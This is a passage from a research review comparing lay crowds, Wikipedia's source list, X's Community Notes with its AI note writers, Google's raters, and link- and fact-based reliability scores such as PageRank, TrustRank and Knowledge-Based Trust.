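The choice of articles may be one reason the crowd lost in Godel and colleagues' study. Allen and colleagues used articles from both mainstream and poor sources, whereas Godel and colleagues used only articles from poor ones, which left fewer easy cases. Resnick and colleagues later had other people rate 98 of the same articles. The journalists' ratings in that study correlated with one another at only 0.47, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, so the articles were hard for everyone. Yet a panel of 19 laypeople predicted a journalist's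 rating better than the average of three other journalists did. The articles alone therefore do not explain why the crowd lost.

A better explanation is that Godel and colleagues' raters often had to judge articles before any fact-check or follow-up report existed. In the other two studies, people judged articles weeks, months or even longer after publication, when the facts were more widely known. The professionals in Godel and colleagues' study faced the same deadline as the raters, but they had more practice at investigating stories that nobody else had checked.

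The amount of text probably matters less. Allen and colleagues' raters saw a headline and one sentence, whereas Godel and colleagues' raters received the full article. More text should normally help, so it doesn't seem to explain why Godel and colleagues' raters did worse, though a well-written false article might persuade people whom its headline would not.

The scoring method may matter a great deal. Suppose 45% of laypeople call each false article false, and 15% say the same of each true article. A majority vote would miss every false article, but ranking the articles by their share of "false" votes would separate them perfectly. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) cites a reanalysis by Martel and colleagues that used scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts and found that small crowds did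 as well as a professional or better in both Godel and colleagues' data and Allen and colleagues' data. A platform that labels posts as false would still have to choose a cut-off without knowing which posts are false.

### Letting raters search

Resnick and colleagues tested whether laypeople do better if they have to look for evidence, as lateral readers do. They used 368 articles, which made up most of the two earlier collections, and ran three versions of the task. In the first, raters only read the article. In the second, they also had to search the web and paste in the best evidence they found. In the third, they looked at up to four links the searchers had found. The researchers collected 54 ratings per article in each version, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

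The researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well its average rating matched that of one journalist who was not on the panel. A single journalist scored 0.65, and panels of two and three journalists scored 0.70 and 0.73.

| | Read only | Searched | Saw others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one layperson with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
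| Laypeople needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between two laypeople | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Calculated limit for a very large crowd | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

People who saw the same links agreed with one another more than people who searched alone. A single rater did equally well either way, but a large panel did better if its members had searched separately, because shared links also produce shared errors. The last row shows this effect by applying the limit r/√c to the figures above it. The formula fits the data well, predicting a correlation of about 0.75 for 18 searchers, compared with the measured 0.74.

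Search seems to have helped a lot, but some of the improvement may have come from the searchers being more diligent. Only 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick was a paid consultant for the company until May 2020.

Crowd workers who search the web may also be finding the fact-checkers' verdicts. *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of statements checked by PolitiFact in which about 73% of workers used PolitiFact's website as their source. Such a crowd mostly repeats a professional verdict, so it would not help with claims that no professional has checked.

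Roitero and colleagues therefore built a search engine that left PolitiFact out of its results. They asked workers to judge 60 recent statements about COVID-19, give a link and explain their answer in writing. Ten people judged each statement. The crowd could still distinguish true statements from false ones, which suggests that searchers can do more than copy PolitiFact's conclusions, although other websites might have repeated them. When the researchers repeated the task over the next four months, the time elapsed greatly affected the quality of the judgments.

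Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, who include several members of Godel's team, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024) that people who searched for information about new false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Resnick and colleagues warn that a publisher could exploit this by planting "corroborating" pages for raters to find.

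Raters who see one another's scores can also lose their independence. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* describes an experiment in which 4,000 people in 80 communities rated messages one after another. Seeing earlier ratings helped people in politically mixed communities but misled those in segregated ones about false messages. In the segregated communities, the first raters tended to believe whatever suited their side, and later raters followed them.

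### Choosing the raters

Some laypeople agree with fact-checkers much more than others. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, those who agreed more knew more about politics, did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, and preferred the Democratic Party. Excluding everyone else did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the average correlation between two fact-checkers. Godel and colleagues also got their best results from politically knowledgeable people, although simple votes by such crowds still reached only 64%.

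Choosing raters for their agreement with professionals would undermine one of the main reasons for using a crowd. In Resnick and colleagues' study, seven liberals who had searched for evidence were enough to match three journalists, while 18 conservatives could not match two. A platform that selected raters this way would therefore choose mostly liberals, and conservatives would have the same complaint about the crowd that they have about fact-checkers. For this reason, Allen and colleagues avoided paying laypeople for agreeing with the fact-checkers.

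As Resnick and colleagues say, these data cannot settle whether liberals are better judges or merely share the journalists' biases. Searching brought liberals and conservatives closer together. On political articles from Allen and colleagues' collection, the correlation between their ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.81. We would expect this if evidence moved both sides toward the truth, but also if both had found the same mainstream coverage.

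Which raters do best also depends on which experts they have to match. For *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 4,000 ratings of 50 articles about climate science from journalism students, freelance workers, journalists and scientists. The crowd's performance varied with the raters' backgrounds and politics, and with the type of article. The journalists and scientists applied different criteria, so a crowd could match one profession but not the other. Allen and colleagues add that scientists largely agree on this topic, which makes it easier than most political news.

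### Showing crowd ratings to readers

Even accurate ratings may not change what people do. Celadin and colleagues tested whether a crowd's labels work as well as experts' labels. They showed 24 published headlines, half of them false, to 1,627 Americans and asked how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw no ratings. The other two groups saw a rating of one to five stars for the source on half of the headlines. These ratings came from Pennycook and Rand's eight fact-checkers for one group and their 970 laypeople for the other, and the researchers told each group who had supplied them.

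The fact-checkers' star ratings reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 8.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the laypeople's ratings reduced it by 4.2. Neither had a detectable effect on true headlines. The fact-checkers' ratings might have had a larger effect because of the experts' authority, or because they separated good sources from bad ones more sharply than the laypeople's ratings, which gave even mainstream outlets mediocre scores.

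The choice of headlines made the labels look as useful as possible. All the false headlines came from seven sites known for fabrication or gross distortion, and all the true ones came from highly rated sources, so the star ratings always matched the headlines' accuracy. They would not have matched for the widely viewed, misleading vaccine headline from a well-regarded outlet.

People's intentions in a survey may also differ from their behaviour. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports a randomised trial in which researchers added source labels to people's social feeds and search results. After three weeks, browsing data from 968 participants showed no detectable average change in how much news they read from low-quality sources. Both results could be right, because that trial measured reading, while Celadin and colleagues asked about sharing. Sharing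 is often a snap decision, which a label may influence more easily than a reading habit.

A more recent experiment found no advantage for experts. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) randomly assigned 102 people to see corrections of false posts on X either from expert fact-checkers or from a crowd, in the style of X's Community Notes. Both kinds of correction reduced confidence in the false posts. The title's claim that the crowd's corrections were as effective is stronger than the evidence, because with about 51 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an advantage for either side only if it exceeded half a standard deviation. The study also tested corrections of individual posts, not ratings of sources.

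Little research has been done outside the United States, and the American results may not hold elsewhere. Rand told MIT News that the dynamics could differ in countries with a weaker tradition of press freedom, where people may have grown up seeing state media as familiar and respectable. Penalising unfamiliar sites would then favour the government's version of events.

The method of balancing also depends on a feature of American politics: the two parties are roughly equal in size, so giving them equal weight changes the result only a little. In a country with six parties, or one divided mainly between an ethnic majority and a small minority, somebody has to decide which groups count and how much weight each gets. A simple average would let the majority outvote the minority on whether reports of the minority's mistreatment are true, a danger that Allen and colleagues also raise. Equal weights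 would prevent that, but a few hundred organised members of a small group could then swing a site's rating.

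## Wikipedia, Community Notes and search raters: lay judgment in public use

Three large public systems face organised groups, volunteer shortages and endless arguments, which most experiments leave out. Wikipedia's volunteer editors classify sources. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write and rate Community Notes, which are short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Google pays ordinary people to rate web pages and search results. These systems aren't experiments and have no control groups, but they have run for years on real material. Wikipedia and X also publish enough data for outsiders to study the results.

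### Wikipedia's perennial sources list

Wikipedia's editors debate which sources are reliable enough to cite, mostly on a public page called the Reliable Sources Noticeboard. In 2018 they began to summarise the outcomes in the perennial sources list, to avoid repeating the same arguments every few months.

A source normally gets onto the list after two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment. In a request for comment, an editor asks whether the source is generally reliable, generally unreliable, somewhere in between, or so prone to publishing falsehoods that Wikipedia should "deprecate" it. Anyone can reply, usually for about 30 days. An editor who took no part then reads the replies and states the consensus, if there is one. That editor is supposed to give more weight to arguments based on evidence and Wikipedia's policies than to the number of people on each side.

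The laboratory crowds rated sources in seconds without conferring. Wikipedia's editors see one another's evidence, often including failed fact checks, and one person interprets the result. The editors lose the benefits of independent judgment but can correct each other's mistakes.

D’Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, counted the domains in each category on 30 March 2023:

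| Category | Domains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 184 | editors can normally cite it within its field |
| No consensus | 137 | depends on the case |
| Generally unreliable | 178 | editors should normally find something better |
| Deprecated | 125 | the software warns anyone who tries to cite it |
| Blacklisted | 569 | the software refuses the link, usually because of past spam |

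Bad sources dominate Wikipedia's list because it covers only sources that people keep arguing about. Editors can still cite a deprecated source for a few purposes, such as describing the source's own views.

Editors follow the list. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) tracked 54 domains that editors had deprecated or blacklisted by September 2021. The share of English Wikipedia articles citing at least one of these domains fell from 0.95% before the list began to 0.17%, or about 11,000 articles, by March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 dubious sites on a list compiled outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65%. Wikipedia's own classification therefore seems to have mattered more than any general clean-up of bad sources.

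Editors also removed citations to the condemned sources faster. The median citation lasted 146 days in the year before its source was classified and 45 days in the year after. (These figures leave out the Daily Mail and The Sun, whose status editors kept disputing.) Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, since editors tend to classify a source when they are already turning against it. In the most-viewed articles, the use of risky sources had been falling since 2016.

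None of this shows that the categories are correct, and comparing them with professional ratings doesn't settle the matter. D'Ignazi and colleagues found 272 of the 1,156 listed sources in MBFC's database, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly aligned. One reason may be that the list also judges platforms such as X and YouTube, where the question is whether anyone checks what users post. Wikipedia's editors also classify MBFC as generally unreliable.

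### Predicting the list from editors' behaviour

Editors also judge sources without discussing them, by leaving a citation alone or deleting it. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested whether this behaviour could predict a source's reliability category. They used the full edit histories of articles on five subjects to compute 52 measures for each cited domain, such as how many articles cited it, how long the citations lasted, and whether the people who removed them had registered accounts. They then trained a model to separate generally reliable domains from unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted ones. The model used no text from the sources or the articles, so the method can be applied in any language.

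On English articles about climate change, the program correctly classified 83% of the unreliable domains and 80% of the reliable ones. Citations to reliable sources tended to stay in articles for a larger share of the time after someone first added them. When a source was unreliable, the person who finally removed it was more often a registered editor.

One of the program's mistakes was to rate ResearchGate, where academics upload their papers, as reliable. The list rates it as unreliable because nobody reviews the uploads, but editors may link to its free copies of articles that journals have reviewed.

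Just over half of the 281 domains in the test were unreliable, but such domains are probably much rarer among citations in general. If one domain in ten were unreliable, the program would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 domains and wrongly flag 18, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. The program could still usefully suggest sites for editors to examine, because the articles in the study cited 376,566 domains, over 300 times as many as the list covers.

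Part of the program's success is circular, since editors delete citations to sources that are rated unreliable on the list. When the researchers used only edits from before July 2018, the predictions were notably worse, but editors' behaviour still helped somewhat to predict reliability. The result from these earlier edits is better evidence that many small decisions can add up to a judgment of a source.

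The method also worked less well in language editions with fewer editors. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of sources it finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from about 0.80 in the largest editions to 0.65 in medium-sized ones. For climate change, it beat guessing in only 44% of the small editions. When the researchers trained it on MBFC's ratings instead of the list, only 32% of the sites it flagged had low MBFC ratings. As with the false warnings above, this may be partly because there were few low-rated sites to find.

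### Does the list favour the left?

Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, measured the political leaning of the news that English Wikipedia cited in May 2020. They scored each outlet by the politics of its Facebook audience, from -2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. The average citation scored -0.51, which they call a moderate liberal lean. An outlet would score about the same if its audience were 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative. The lean persisted when they took MBFC's factual grades into account, so a preference for outlets that MBFC rates as accurate does not explain it.

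An outlet's slant can differ from its audience's politics, and the study had no baseline score for a neutral selection. If most large newsrooms have liberal audiences, editors who picked articles at random would also produce a negative average. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Wikipedia's host, the Wikimedia Foundation, ask researchers to separate bias that already exists in the media from bias that editors add. They also object that Yang and Colavizza could score only 16.6% of all citations, but most of the others weren't to news, and the scored ones equal more than half of the estimated 8.9 million news citations.

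Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now one of its fiercest critics, wants editors to abandon the list. *Abolish source blacklists* points out that the list rates The New York Times, CNN, The Nation and Mother Jones as generally reliable, rates the New York Post and The Federalist as generally unreliable, and deprecates Breitbart and the Daily Caller. Editors say the list is not official policy but treat it as binding. Sanger argues that Wikipedia has therefore delayed or dismissed true stories that disfavoured outlets reported first, such as the one about Hunter Biden's laptop. He also argues that it leaves out conservative and religious opinion, and that conservatives who run into these rules give up editing. He would let editors cite a much wider range of sources, provided they attribute controversial views to the people who hold them.

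Johnson and colleagues give the usual defence of the list, though not in reply to Sanger. A biased source can still be reliable, and editors may cite it. Neutrality on Wikipedia means representing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not giving each side equal space. The list summarises current consensus without making "inflexible rulings", and many entries depend on context. HuffPost, for example, counts as reliable except on politics, and Forbes counts as reliable only for articles by its own staff.

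Sanger is largely right that the list is binding in practice, at least for its lowest categories. Johnson and colleagues write that Wikipedia has no list of sources that editors can never use, but Baigutanova and colleagues, several of whom also worked for Wikimedia, say that deprecated and blacklisted sources should not be used in any context. Editors remove such citations quickly, which supports Baigutanova and colleagues' description.

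The charge of unfairness is harder to assess. One would have to count both the true and the false stories that the list kept out, since a few true stories don't show that a disfavoured outlet is reliable. One would also have to check whether editors forgive more errors in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones. Attributing claims to their sources would help with opinions, but readers would still have to judge whether the source of a factual claim is reliable.

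### How Community Notes decides what to show

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write notes, usually with a link to a source, and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X uses a method called bridging, which scores a note by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another, rather than by its total votes. Other users see the note only if its score is high enough.

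The program predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The average is taken over all ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The rater term is high for people who rate nearly every note helpful. The two viewpoint numbers account for ratings that follow a rater's usual side. The note term captures the remaining approval, and only this term counts toward whether the note is shown.

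The program has no data on anybody's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, so people who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint numbers. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these viewpoint numbers closely match political leaning, with the left below zero and the right above.

In an invented example, 80 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of -1 and 20 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of 1 rate two notes. The overall average is 0.30, and all rater terms are 0.

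| | Left finds it helpful | Right finds it helpful | All raters | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives a rating of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the left and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the right, which matches the actual ratings exactly. A simple vote would favour A, but X's published threshold for the note term is about 0.40, so only B would appear.

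In this simple case, the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the overall average. Bridging is therefore similar to using the politically balanced crowd from the experiments, but without having to ask raters for their party. That would be useful in countries without two main parties, though a single viewpoint number can't represent several separate divisions at once.

Bridging also makes it easy for a minority to block a note. If three of the 20 right-leaning raters changed their rating of note B to "not helpful", overall approval would fall only from 75% to 72%, but the note term would drop to 0.375, too low for the note to appear. X's real program has further safeguards, such as ignoring raters with poor records. Even so, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that coordinated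 groups may be able to suppress valid notes.

Finally, the program holds back notes with few ratings by pulling every note term toward zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome that pull. If the pull were as strong as five ratings of zero and the other terms stayed fixed, B's term would fall from 0.45 to 0.43 with 100 ratings, but to 0.30 with only ten. X's team says that in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to be shown.

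### What the notes cite

Community Notes rates notes on single posts, so it produces no score for a source. But most notes contain links, which show what sources people use to persuade the other side. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023. About 89% had at least one link. Half of all links went to media outlets, 18% to public authorities, 14% to social media posts, 7% to scientific literature, 6% to encyclopedias and 3% to professional fact-checkers.

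That 3% probably understates how much the notes depend on professionals. News agencies such as AP and Reuters publish fact checks too, and a writer can learn from a fact check without linking to it. Augenstein and colleagues say that crowds tend to rely on professional work for complex claims, which may require calling an expert or a witness.

The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if it had a link. If half of raters found a note helpful without a link, about 70% would find a similar note helpful with one. Links to professional fact-checkers helped most, raising the odds by 30%, compared with 9% for media outlets and 3% for scientific literature.

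Political bias had a smaller effect. Notes that linked to a highly biased site were about 10% less likely to be rated helpful than notes that linked to a site with little bias. On political posts, where one would expect raters to care most about bias, the source's bias made no significant difference, although the paper's title implies that the effect is general. The bias ratings covered only half of the links and came from MBFC, so this part of the study depends on a professional judgment of the sources.

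### Few notes and late notes

Most Community Notes never appear on X. In June 2026, X showed 10.4% of the human-written notes that had received at least ten ratings or a verdict, and raters rejected 9.0%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's Community Notes team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The other four-fifths had no verdict. The share of all notes that appear must be lower still, because many never get ten ratings.

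The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes on breaking political news may well do worse, because they can't be checked against a large scientific literature as vaccine notes can. A note needs time to win approval from both sides, and Augenstein and colleagues give the average delay as 15.5 hours. Reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached, according to another study cited by Miller and colleagues, but many people have already seen the post by then.

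Political claims, on which raters disagree most, are the hardest for this system. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (eNCA, October 2026) reported a study that found X's notes had missed the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections. Readers can't tell whether a post lacks a note because it needed no correction, or because nobody wrote one or raters didn't agree on it.

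Other platforms have copied the system anyway. YouTube began a trial in June 2024 and TikTok in April 2025, according to Vu and Saling. Meta went furthest, announcing in January 2025 that Community Notes would replace its professional fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Posts that fact-checkers labelled false used to lose algorithmic promotion, but posts with a Community Note do not, according to Augenstein and colleagues. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*.

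Meta's early results are poor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. This measure favours professionals because it omits any posts that only the crowd corrected, but 3% is still very low for a system meant to replace them. After the midterms, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reported that notes did reach politicians' posts, but that amateurs behaved differently from professionals and did not always check facts.

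### AI writers and human raters

X has tackled the shortage of notes by letting AI write them. Since September 2025 anyone who passes a quality test can connect an AI writer, and the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86%. The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the company's Grok model. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of those shown, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everyone else's. DiResta (2026), who describes building an independent AI writer in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the AI share over time.

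Human raters still decide which notes appear, and they seem to like AI-written ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The difference was nearly the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

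X nevertheless showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average score than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many notes would have been shown.

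X optimized the Community Writer even more directly for approval by training it on notes that people had found helpful. One program skips posts that are unlikely to earn a successful note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers a lot of time, as the writer's notes accounted for only 22% of all ratings. But a true note that one side dislikes is unlikely to succeed under these rules, so the writer may learn to avoid the disputes in which readers most need help.

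Relying on one writer also makes shared errors more likely, as shared links did in Resnick and colleagues' experiment. On 42% of the posts that had a successful note, only AI writers had proposed any. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that human contributors were satisfied with the AI's version, but it also means that raters had no human writer's account of the evidence to compare with it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a mixed approach that X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes.

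### Google's search quality raters

Google employs about 16,000 raters around the world through outside contractors. They are laypeople who have to pass a test on Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, a public document of more than 170 pages. They mainly grade the quality of a page, from "lowest" to "highest", and how well a search result meets the needs of the person who typed the query. A thoroughly researched history of aspirin would score high on the first scale but low on the second if the person wanted to know the maximum dose.

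To judge page quality, raters consider the author's experience and expertise, the site's authority and, above all, whether the page is trustworthy. The standard is stricter for subjects that could affect people's health, money or safety, or the welfare of society. Since January 2025 the guidelines have also required the lowest grade for pages that consist almost entirely of copied or AI-generated material with little effort or originality.

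Much of this is lateral reading written down as a procedure. Raters have to look for what independent sources say about a site and its authors, and should believe those sources if they contradict the site's description of itself. Under the guidelines, if a small organisation has no reputation to find, that counts neither for nor against it. The crowds in Pennycook and Rand's experiment, by contrast, distrusted almost every site they didn't know.

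When engineers want to change Google's search algorithm, raters grade results from the old and new versions, and Google uses their grades to help decide which version to use. Google says that raters' scores do not directly change the rankings of the pages they grade.

Google has also used raters' scores to train ranking models, not just to test finished changes. In September 2025, a federal court ruling on remedies in the US government's antitrust case against Google described two of these models, RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT, as trained partly on the scores. Google gets around the problem of coverage by having people grade a sample of pages and using programs trained on those scores to rank the rest of the web, so raters' judgments can affect pages that no rater has seen.

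Google's system removes gatekeepers only in the weak sense, because the company's specialists write the standard that the raters apply. People can also apply the same standard differently, as the DISCERN health questionnaire showed. Google's raters may apply theirs more consistently because they are tested and given long instructions, but Google publishes only the instructions, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Researchers could test this by training lay people on the public guidelines and having them grade sites that experts have also rated, including many little-known and middling ones.

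## Reliability estimated from links, audiences and cross-checked facts

Google's original ranking method needed no raters. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank at Stanford University in the 1990s. It treats a link from one page to another as a vote. Votes from pages that have many votes themselves count for more, and a page that links to several others splits its vote among them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give a formula that, with the usual setting of 0.85, comes to:

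score of a page = 0.85 × Σ (score of each page linking to it ÷ number of links on that page) + 0.15 ÷ N

Here N is the number of pages on the web. The last term gives every page a small equal share, even if nobody links to it.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A newspaper and a specialist newsletter both link to a gossip page to debunk a false story it published. The newspaper also links to the newsletter, and the gossip page links only to the newspaper. Each page starts with a third of the total score. In the first round the gossip page gets half of the newspaper's score and all of the newsletter's, so its new score is 0.85 × (0.17 + 0.33) + 0.05, or about 0.48. Repeating the calculation eventually gives stable scores.

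| | Newspaper | Newsletter | Gossip page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Round 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Round 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Final | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The gossip page ranks first, although both links to it are criticisms. PageRank counts links regardless of why people made them, so it measures prominence.

Link-based ranking is also easy to manipulate, because anyone can create thousands of pages that link to one target. Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total PageRank. The second group contained 665 very prominent sites, yet almost 20% of those sampled were spam, meaning sites built to deceive search engines. Half of the sites sampled from the ninth and tenth groups were spam.

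### Spreading trust from a few good sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues' remedy, TrustRank, changes only the last term of the formula. It gives the whole 0.15 to a small "seed" of sites that an expert has approved, instead of sharing it among all sites. Trust then flows outward along the links. The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A network of fake sites, however large, gets no trust unless a chain of links leads to it from the seed.

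To find seeds, the researchers looked for sites whose links lead to many others. They took the top 25,000, dropped those missing from the major web directories, and examined 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178, each with an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university, government body or company.

These 178 seeds were enough to clear almost all the spam from the five highest groups. Spam sites in PageRank's second group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank. Lower down, TrustRank helped much less. In the top ten groups together, 86% of the sampled sites were good, hardly more than the 82% in the whole sample. About 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all zero, whether they were good or bad.

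The experiment shows that a few expert judgments can help a lot against spam, but it did not test factual accuracy. A site that gives false medical advice in good faith might not use any tricks to fool search engines. One researcher judged both the seeds and the test sites, although he had first studied how professional spam-hunters worked.

In the three-page example, making the newspaper the only seed gives it a score of 0.45, the gossip page 0.36 and the newsletter 0.19. The gossip page still scores higher than the newsletter because a trusted site links to it. Spammers can get such links by posting them on the message boards of good sites or by building "honey pots", pages that attract links by offering something useful, such as copied software manuals. Hidden links on these pages then pass the benefit on to spam.

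*Mapping the Media Landscape* (Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether links also carry information about accuracy, using a map of the links among 17,000 news outlets drawn from 100 million articles. Outlets that MBFC graded "high" for factuality started with a value of 1, and those graded "low" started with −1. The researchers hid a fifth of the grades at a time and predicted them from the values that reached those outlets along the links.

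Predictions based on an outlet's own links had an F1 score of only 0.20 for low-grade outlets, compared with 0.72 for predictions based on who linked to the outlet. The best version, in which values flow along the links and partly return, reached 0.77 and classified 98.1% of outlets correctly.

The 98.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The test appears to have left out the 1,391 outlets that MBFC grades "mixed", which are probably the hardest to classify. Random guessing also got an F1 of 0.07 for low-grade outlets, which implies that only about 4% of the outlets tested were low-grade. If so, always answering "high" would have been right about 96% of the time, not the 84% the researchers report. The F1 of 0.77 is better evidence that links help identify inaccurate outlets.

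MBFC supplied both the starting values and the correct answers, so this is scaling in the weak sense. A site's owner can't easily control which other sites link to it, but can buy links or trade them with other sites.

### Checking sites against each other's facts

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, examined what websites state rather than how they are linked. The researchers, who all worked at Google, used 16 programs to extract simple three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages.

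Like the truth-discovery algorithms described earlier, the method uses the facts on a site to estimate the site's accuracy, and the accuracy of the sites stating a fact to estimate whether it is true. But the extraction programs made far more errors than the websites did. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy of the sites and the programs at the same time, to avoid penalising sites for the programs' errors.

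The paper's example has eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The programs report "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, so counting reports gives a tie. However, three programs largely agree, while most of the mistaken reports of "Kenya" come from the other two. The method gives those two little weight, which leaves "USA" ahead by four pages to two.

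Suppose each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers. A page would give "USA" with probability 0.6 if that were the right answer, and with probability 0.4/10 = 0.04 if it were wrong. Each page therefore multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 15. A lead of two pages makes "USA" 15² = 225 times as likely as "Kenya", and its overall probability is 99.5%.

A site's score is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts that the extraction programs may have misread. Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts, which were enough to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, about a fifth of the sites in their data.

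To check the results, the researchers randomly chose 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. A site passed if at least nine facts were correct, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine concerned the site's main subject, and most were not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Most of the others failed because too many of their facts were trivial, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. The researchers did not check a random sample of low-scoring sites in the same way, so the test does not show how often the method underrates a good site.

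Among 2,000 random websites, the researchers found the scores "almost orthogonal" to PageRank, a measure of prominence, so knowing one barely helps predict the other. Only 20 of the 85 sites that passed had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

This method comes closer than the others to doing without gatekeepers in the strong sense, because nobody rates a source at any stage. It still needs a reference set of facts to start from. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a collaboratively built database of facts, to set the initial accuracy of sites and programs. This raised the method's score for separating true facts from false ones, where 1 is perfect, from 0.44 to 0.69. Freebase also supplied most of the correct answers for that test, so some of the gain may be circular.

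The method suits stable facts that many sites repeat, such as birthplaces. When a newspaper is first to report something, there is little to compare the report with. The method also can't detect a misleading headline over an accurate story. A health site that publishes false claims about vaccines could still score well if the programs extracted only its correct details about hospitals and doctors.

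Copying is the easiest way to game the method. If someone added three pages listing "Kenya", and the method rated them as reliable as the others, five pages would support "Kenya" and four "USA", and the method would calculate that "Kenya" was 15 times as likely. It would rate the new pages as less reliable if their other claims were wrong, but a forger could fill them with correct facts copied from elsewhere. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for detecting copied material could not yet handle billions of sources.

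They report no use of the scores in Google's search rankings. BrightEdge's *What is Knowledge-Based Trust?*, an undated explainer from a search marketing company, also says Google was not yet using the scores for ranking.

### Politically mixed audiences

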